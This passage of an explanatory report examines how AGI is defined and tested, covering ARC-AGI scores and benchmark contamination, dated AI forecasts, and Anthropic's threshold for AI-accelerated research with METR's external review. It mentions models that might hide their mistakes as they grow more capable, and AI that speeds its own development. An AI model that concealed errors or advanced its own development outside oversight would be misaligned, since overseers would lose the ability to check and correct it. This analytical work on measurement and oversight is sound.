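|---|---|---|---|
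| Imitation game (1950) | Whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation | The judges | Judges reliably spot the machine |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work | Nobody named | People still do most such work better |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | Rank among people, and range of tasks | Nobody named | A low rank or a narrow range |
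| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten abilities, worth 10% each | Anyone | Any score below 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Testers, with an outside audit | No stated cut-off, but a score below the human median on any faculty counts as a significant weakness |

Turing noticed that a machine might fail the imitation game by doing arithmetic too accurately, so a failure shows only that judges can tell it from a person. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify how to measure "most", which makes it hard to show that a system fails. If a system outperformed people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations paid only 40% of all wages, it would meet the definition if "most" were measured by number of occupations, but not if it were measured by wages.

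Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI much more specifically, using tasks such as explaining what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, judging which of two notes is higher and drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so a tester can write new questions that no model has trained on. But two testers can reach different totals. If one awards 100% and the other 96%, the definition doesn't settle which is right.

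Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with human volunteers on held-out tasks, under the same conditions. The volunteers would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Nobody can yet run the full comparison, because good tests are missing for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

Most people would fail a test for AGI that required beating the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, only about one person in eleven would pass.

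### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose the pass mark is 80, and a system scores 95 out of 100 on nine abilities but 15 on the tenth, remembering what it learned last week.

| Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average, each ability worth 10% | 87 | Pass |
| Average, with memory worth 20% | 79 | Fail |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 79 | Fail |
| Every ability must reach 80 | 15 on the weakest | Fail |

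Every row describes the same system. A firm that wants a report by this evening may not care that the system will retain nothing from the job by Monday, so the plain average suits it well enough. A firm that wants a system for long-term work should use the last rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem at the top of their scale, because an average of 100% requires 100% on everything, whatever the weights. But the weights affect how far away AGI appears to be, and so does the kind of average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated GPT-5's score using three kinds. The ordinary average was 58 (a point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give), the geometric mean was 16, and the harmonic mean, which is pulled down further by low scores, was 0. The 16 is partly an artefact, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would have made the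 geometric mean zero if Fourati had not replaced that score with a tiny positive number.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### ARC-AGI and its three versions

The AI researcher François Chollet took the other approach and tried to measure learning itself with a benchmark called ARC-AGI, released in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every enclosed area turns yellow. The tasks need no language or outside knowledge, each has its own rule, and the ones used for official scores are private. These features were meant to make memorisation useless. Two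 people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two harder versions of the benchmark. The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results*, Chollet's figures as quoted by Willison (2024), and a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

| Version | Released | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
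|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 87.5% in December 2024, 98.5% by November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% in April 2025 | 89.2% by June 2026, 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% at launch | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, 100% in November |

The first version lasted five years, the second about 15 months and the third less than six.

Language models did badly on the first version of the benchmark until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this "surprising and important", although OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public examples.

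The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers could prepare models for the benchmark's private tasks without seeing them. A model invents tasks like the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, few private ones are really new to the model. The foundation believes this had happened, deliberately or not, by the time models beat the second version. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

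The third version consists of small video games with no instructions and no stated goal. The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the AI's number of moves, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a human. At launch, the best models made very little progress. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as slowly as the limit allows, would have scored about 0.27%.

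ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts human performance at 100%, but that figure doesn't describe a typical person. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it, so as many as eight could have failed at any game it kept.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, one from each of two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

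Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW's own coverage had also made. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

The foundation had planned to publish official scores without any harness, arguing that a real AGI wouldn't need outside help. An earlier trial supported this policy. A harness that researchers had built around three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's features, by contrast, were not made for these games, and any developer can use them. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with people. But that score reflects the model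 and OpenAI's software together, and the foundation now publishes both figures.

Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This refuted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, far more than the roughly $13 the foundation had paid its human players for each game they tried.

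ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It expects an AGI to pass its test, but said at launch that a pass would not be proof of AGI. It repeated this in September, explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Other results support its caution. Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

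### Have the goalposts moved?

To many people this looks like a familiar trick. Their complaint has four steps:

1. Sceptics said that only a generally intelligent machine could pass some test.
2. A machine passed it under the agreed conditions.
3. The sceptics then said that the test had never measured general intelligence, and their only new evidence was the pass.
4. No result could ever change their minds, so their denials carry no weight.

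The sceptics reply with an argument of their own:

1. A score is evidence of general ability only if no narrower method could have produced it.
2. The machine used a narrower method.
3. The test therefore measured less than everyone had thought.
4. People should discard the test, and whether the machine is generally intelligent remains an open question.

Both arguments are reasonable. Which one applies depends on what the sceptics said beforehand and whether anything besides the pass itself points to a narrower method.

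The first step of the complaint is wrong about ARC Prize, which never said that only an AGI could pass its test. It is also wrong about the post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, which says in advance that even a score of 100% would not show that a system is AGI.

The sceptics have independent evidence about ARC-AGI-2. Gemini's colour codes show that it had learned the format, though not how much this raised its score. The foundation's results are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but a high score on ARC-AGI-2's grids did not guarantee the ability to learn an unfamiliar game.

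ARC-AGI-3 gives the sceptics much less evidence. A contributor to the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that models would do well, that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test, and that ARC-AGI-4 would follow. Models did well, and the foundation is working on its next benchmark. But the foundation did not accuse OpenAI of gaming the test, and it called Astra's result a major milestone.

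Declaring in advance that a pass would prove nothing protects a sceptic from the charge of moving the goalposts, but it doesn't make the pass irrelevant. The post about o3's 3% treated failure on such problems as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. Anyone who reasons this way has to count a high score as evidence in the other direction. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving soon, expects a high score with 25% probability, and would drop to 10% after a low score. If p is their estimate after a high score, then

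0.20 = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × p

and p is 50%. The less they expected the high score, the more it should move them.

Revising a test is legitimate when there is evidence, beyond the pass itself, that a system used a shortcut, and when the reviser defines a passing result on the new version before anyone takes it. The reviser should also acknowledge what the old test showed. ARC Prize has mostly met this standard. It defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen, and it credits the earlier versions with detecting when models became able to reason.

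It has never said which result would establish AGI, though, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". This idea can still be turned into a test. Calling a system AGI would then mean predicting that designers can no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the system doesn't. A single new game could refute the claim. No number of passes would prove it, but it would be hard to deny if many designers tried for years and found no such task.

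### Is AGI already here, and is it a useful goal?

Three days after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, makes a similar claim but draws on criteria the firm published in August 2025, under which an AGI learns new skills, collaborates and builds its own tools. Forrester had also predicted that a first, "competent" stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and it now judges that Astra has reached it.

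Forrester deserves credit for writing the criteria down 13 months earlier. But it judged Astra against them itself, and the standard is low. Its first stage only requires a system to be effective in one domain under close supervision, which many people would call narrow AI. Forrester concedes that Astra's learning ends with the session and that its collaboration is weak. Forrester's evidence for tool-building is the software Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3, in a separate trial where the model could run code.

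Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition and then turned to a more demanding list from a bet. Marcus didn't need the new list, because the ten-ability definition requires a score of 100% and Marcus could have asked what Astra scored.

Some researchers would prefer to drop the goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that a shared word gives a false impression of a shared aim. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone. They also argue that vague goals lead to bad experiments, because almost any result can be presented as progress and none as a refutation. Definitions, they point out, contain choices about what society should value, such as "economically valuable work", which is presented as a technical matter. They would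 replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They are sceptical of ARC-AGI too, since media attention encourages companies to chase the top score.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for a different reason in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that no capability threshold will have sudden effects on the world, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. If so, even a perfect test for AGI would do little to help a government or an employer decide what to do next.

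The best argument for keeping AGI as a goal is that a list of specific goals can leave out generality. A company could train for every item on the list and still produce a system that fails a task nobody thought to include, much as models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 later failed ARC-AGI-3. People can learn jobs that did not exist when they were at school, and whether a machine can do the same is a reasonable question. Burnell and colleagues add that policymakers cannot plan well without some idea of how close AI is to human abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that contested ideas, such as privacy and fairness, can be useful.

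AGI seems workable as a research direction, where people can pursue different versions of it and compare results. It works much less well when a decision depends on whether someone has reached it.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For several years, the companies had a contract under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened, and Willison describes the companies' attempts to fix this.

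In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, though accountants could still disagree about how much a system could earn in the future. But it is a very poor test of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a highly intelligent system that OpenAI gave away might never qualify.

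In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The agreement settled who would decide, but experts who disagree about what AGI is would have had trouble reaching a verdict that both companies accepted. The 2030 limit meant that a dispute could not continue indefinitely.

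OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they replaced the arrangement two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. The announcement promises certainty and doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

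At Astra's launch in September, Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that the technology writer Siegler quotes from The New Stack. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a formal declaration would have gone to an expert panel, with Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on dates that would apply whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI.

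## Dated forecasts: predictions about AI that can be scored

OpenAI and Microsoft could settle their contract with dates because anyone can check whether a date has passed, and forecasters need dates for the same reason. Other people can score an opinion such as "AI will soon be brilliant at mathematics" only if it comes with a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

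A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong, since events with a 16% chance do sometimes happen. Forecasters are therefore scored on how far their probabilities were from the outcomes. The Brier score for a forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. The rule rewards honesty. Someone who really believes 16% can expect a penalty of about 0.13 by saying so, 0.16 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

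### The Olympiad forecast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about how AI will develop. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps and thinks the details are hard to predict. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their predictions differed, and settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and about 8% win gold.

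In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and reported Yudkowsky's estimate as 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, with a rule for identifying that problem in advance, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

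In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, but they needed two to three days of computation. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule.

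### Did the result count?

Before the contest, Christiano posted detailed rules on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on Manifold, where people bet on forecasts with play money. The system had to exist before the contest and finish within the official time. It could earn no partial credit. A company could mark its own answers if the marking looked defensible, but it could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

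*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model worked within the time limit and that IMO coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score but said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including whether people had helped, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported.

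The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, objected more broadly that students would also do much better if they had days for each problem, if they could work as a team and submit only the best answer, or if teams that did badly could withdraw without telling anyone. He therefore declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

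Tao's point matters a great deal for comparing models with students or with each other, but less for scoring the forecast, where the question was only whether any AI would do it. The answer would still have been yes if ten other companies had tried, failed and kept quiet. The scoring does depend on the companies having described their own runs truthfully.

The wording left other gaps. Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Traders argued over whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would. The challenge that inspired the forecast also required the AI to be open source, a condition Yudkowsky had refused to include. A second Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), covered systems that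 outsiders could use and resolved "no" on the same event. Christiano conceded the original forecast, and the market on it resolved "yes" in December.

### Two to one

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score, given the gold | Brier score if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| A commenter on the post | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

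Both forecasters thought an AI gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky did better, having given it a probability of 0.16 to Christiano's 0.08. The result was therefore twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one, and one who had favoured Christiano nine to one should still favour him 4.5 to one. Forecasters call a factor of two a "bit" of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

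The commenter who said 30% beat Yudkowsky by nearly the same factor, and described the figure as "just an intuition" that the task would be easier than most people thought. If the result vindicated Yudkowsky's whole view of AI, it would vindicate that intuition almost twice as strongly.

Questions like this one are also a very slow way to choose between two views. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% is exactly right for a long series of similar questions. Each question then favours Yudkowsky on average by

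0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

and odds of 100 to one require 6.6 bits, or more than 130 questions.

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. It would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete, because few had invested in proving theorems by machine. Christiano had first suggested that two such forecasters' weights should also shift by a factor of two, but withdrew the recommendation because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

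The choice of problems also helped the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened in only one other year since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50, or "brutal". Models could already solve problems as hard as the first five. Epoch AI thinks the advance was in reliability, because the models submitted one answer to each problem and got five completely right. Mowshowitz was more impressed that general-purpose language models had done it without tools. Christiano had thought a specialised theorem prover was more likely to succeed, but the forecast counted either kind of system equally.

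A larger set of questions gives better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast AI progress and other risks, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records, were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Models beat their expectations on three benchmarks, which is much harder to attribute to luck than one medal.

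### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up.

Seven weeks later Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR had just put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set thought to take people over eight hours. If the January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave only about a 1% chance to anything above 100 hours, which Cotra thought more likely than not by March. Such a large change in seven weeks suggests that the January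 range was too narrow or that Cotra overreacted in March.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. But METR measured it on new, harder tasks, while Cotra's revised forecast was about tasks like the old ones. Cotra had warned in March that METR might be unable to measure the answer. The January forecast looks better for now, but nobody can score the two fairly without deciding which tasks count.

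### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. The writers did not claim that every event would happen on its stated date, and Kokotajlo's own median at the time was 2028. But the scenario contains many details that can be checked. When the writers graded its predictions for 2025, they judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By then, Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to around 2030.

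In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast the other way. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast research was moving at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By that measure, the world was five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%.

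A forecaster who never revises is ignoring evidence, though critics can easily make a date that went from 2027 to 2030 and back look foolish. A better warning sign is a revision that anyone could have predicted. Someone who expects to give an event a 60% chance next month should already give it 60% today, so a date that slips by a year every year shows that the forecaster keeps making the same mistake. The *AI 2027* group has moved its date in both directions, and each time it published the evidence that its earlier numbers had been wrong.

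Lakatos's distinction sets a stricter test, because a patched theory has to predict something new and some of its predictions have to come true. The November revision meets the first condition because it makes a new and surprising prediction. Whether it meets the second depends on what happens in 2027, which could be hard to judge. By the group's definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher if it would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. No company will face that choice, and outsiders can't observe the preference. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, which is reasonable but gives the group an excuse for a missed prediction if a company pauses for a few months.

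The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Anyone who forecasts exactly 50% will get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's failure but reached no firm conclusion, so it is too early to say they have fixed it. For now, their revisions look like honest updating, and the old forecasts are still on record for others to score.

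### Claims that cannot fail on a date

Anyone can test the forecast "AGI by 2030" by waiting until the deadline, provided that its author has defined AGI. No deadline can refute "AGI some day", but if its holder states yearly odds, each year without AGI can still count against it. Suppose one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 1%. Each year without AGI favours the second forecast by a factor of 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, and ten such years favour it by a factor of about 2.6.

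The claim "Advanced AI will cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it" is harder to test, because the direct test is to build the AI. Sceptics complain that people who hold this view rarely predict anything unusual before the catastrophe, so every uneventful year is consistent with it. The Olympiad exchange gives this complaint some support. Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, and found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

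Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to betting on economic growth. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, which Yudkowsky thought was too high. But Christiano saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

The complaint applies equally to people who say that advanced AI will be safe, since only a catastrophe would refute them. If both sides expect the same events next year, those events can't favour either side, which is a reason to be less sure of both views. Either side could make its view easier to test by predicting how weaker systems will behave, for example whether models will hide their mistakes more often as they become more capable.

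Many sceptical claims about AI's abilities are just as open-ended. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, as quoted by Willison, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". A proof arrived sixteen months later. Litt could fairly reply that it had not been clear in July 2025. The weakness of his claim is that no later event could have contradicted it.

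A dated forecast also has to define what would count as success. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, in Gary Marcus's newsletter, dismissed this as "pure fantasy". Neither side had said what an AI must do to be a world-class mathematician, so both could claim to have been right.

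Litt had already made a more informative prediction than the remark about the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, at odds of three to one that AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best in mathematics, without human help and at a comparable cost, by 2030. Those odds imply that Litt put the chance of AI succeeding at no more than 25%. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, more than three years early. A sceptic's dated claim like this one can be proved wrong on any day before the deadline, whereas a prediction that AI will succeed by 2030 can be proved wrong only when the deadline arrives.

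### What good milestones need

A useful milestone has to be hard to reach by a trick. "The first book written by a computer" is a poor test of literary ability, because a program called Racter achieved it in 1984 with a collection of nearly meaningless prose that people bought as a curiosity. The milestone should also be close to what people care about, such as running a legal case rather than passing a bar exam. Forecasters also need to settle awkward details early, as Christiano did with time limits and repeated attempts.

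A useful question must also be one on which the two sides give very different probabilities. If one side gives an event 90% and the other 10%, the result favours one of them by nine to one. If either side's probabilities were right, about three such questions would, on average, produce odds of 100 to one in its favour. Reaching the same odds would take more than 130 questions like the Olympiad one. Questions that divide the two sides this sharply are hard to find, because people with opposite views of the 2030s often make similar predictions for next year.

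*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, calls the infrastructure for AGI forecasting "immature". Too few forecasts have resolved for anyone to know which methods work. Benchmarks stop being useful, often within two years of release, and outsiders can't assess the newest models until companies release them.

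Definitions cause some of the disagreement. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain that way. Different wordings of the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Some disagreement remains even when people share a definition and look at the same data.

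Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of outcomes instead of planning around one date, and to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also found that influential forecasting models lack independent validation, and recommend that outside institutions test the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens. So far, the *AI 2027* group has itself done most of the testing and comparison for its own model.

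## Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold: acting on a measurement that does not settle the question

Sarma and colleagues advised governments to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider their plans. Some AI companies have tried something similar by setting capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they say they will take extra precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026, METR published a measurement so close to this threshold that no one could tell from the numbers alone whether Anthropic had crossed it.

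### The threshold and what it triggers

Better AI can help researchers build even better AI, which then helps them more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point when an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company wrote that it had not reached that point, but that AI was already speeding up its work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, "dramatic acceleration", is the one in dispute. It has three conditions:

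1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
3. The trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

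A sustained rate is one that lasted at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its training compute in a year and finds methods that make each unit of compute three times as effective, so its "effective compute" grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

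Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified what it meant by doubling, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. In July it decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate the same. Its reason was that the two effects might go on cancelling out. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

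Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Under an earlier version of the policy, the company would have stopped at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

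Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. In the second, every competitor with such a model has convincingly shown that it can control catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is a disclosure requirement for the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a model over the threshold, and its redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version, and the reviewer may publish criticism of it. Anthropic also lists precautions for this level of ability, including ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical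 AI development work.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

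METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished internal tests and monitoring.

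By August it was harder to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company wrote in that month's *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its work considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

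The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but wrongly suggested that Anthropic had a measurement ruling out a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

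METR published that review on 5 November alongside a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

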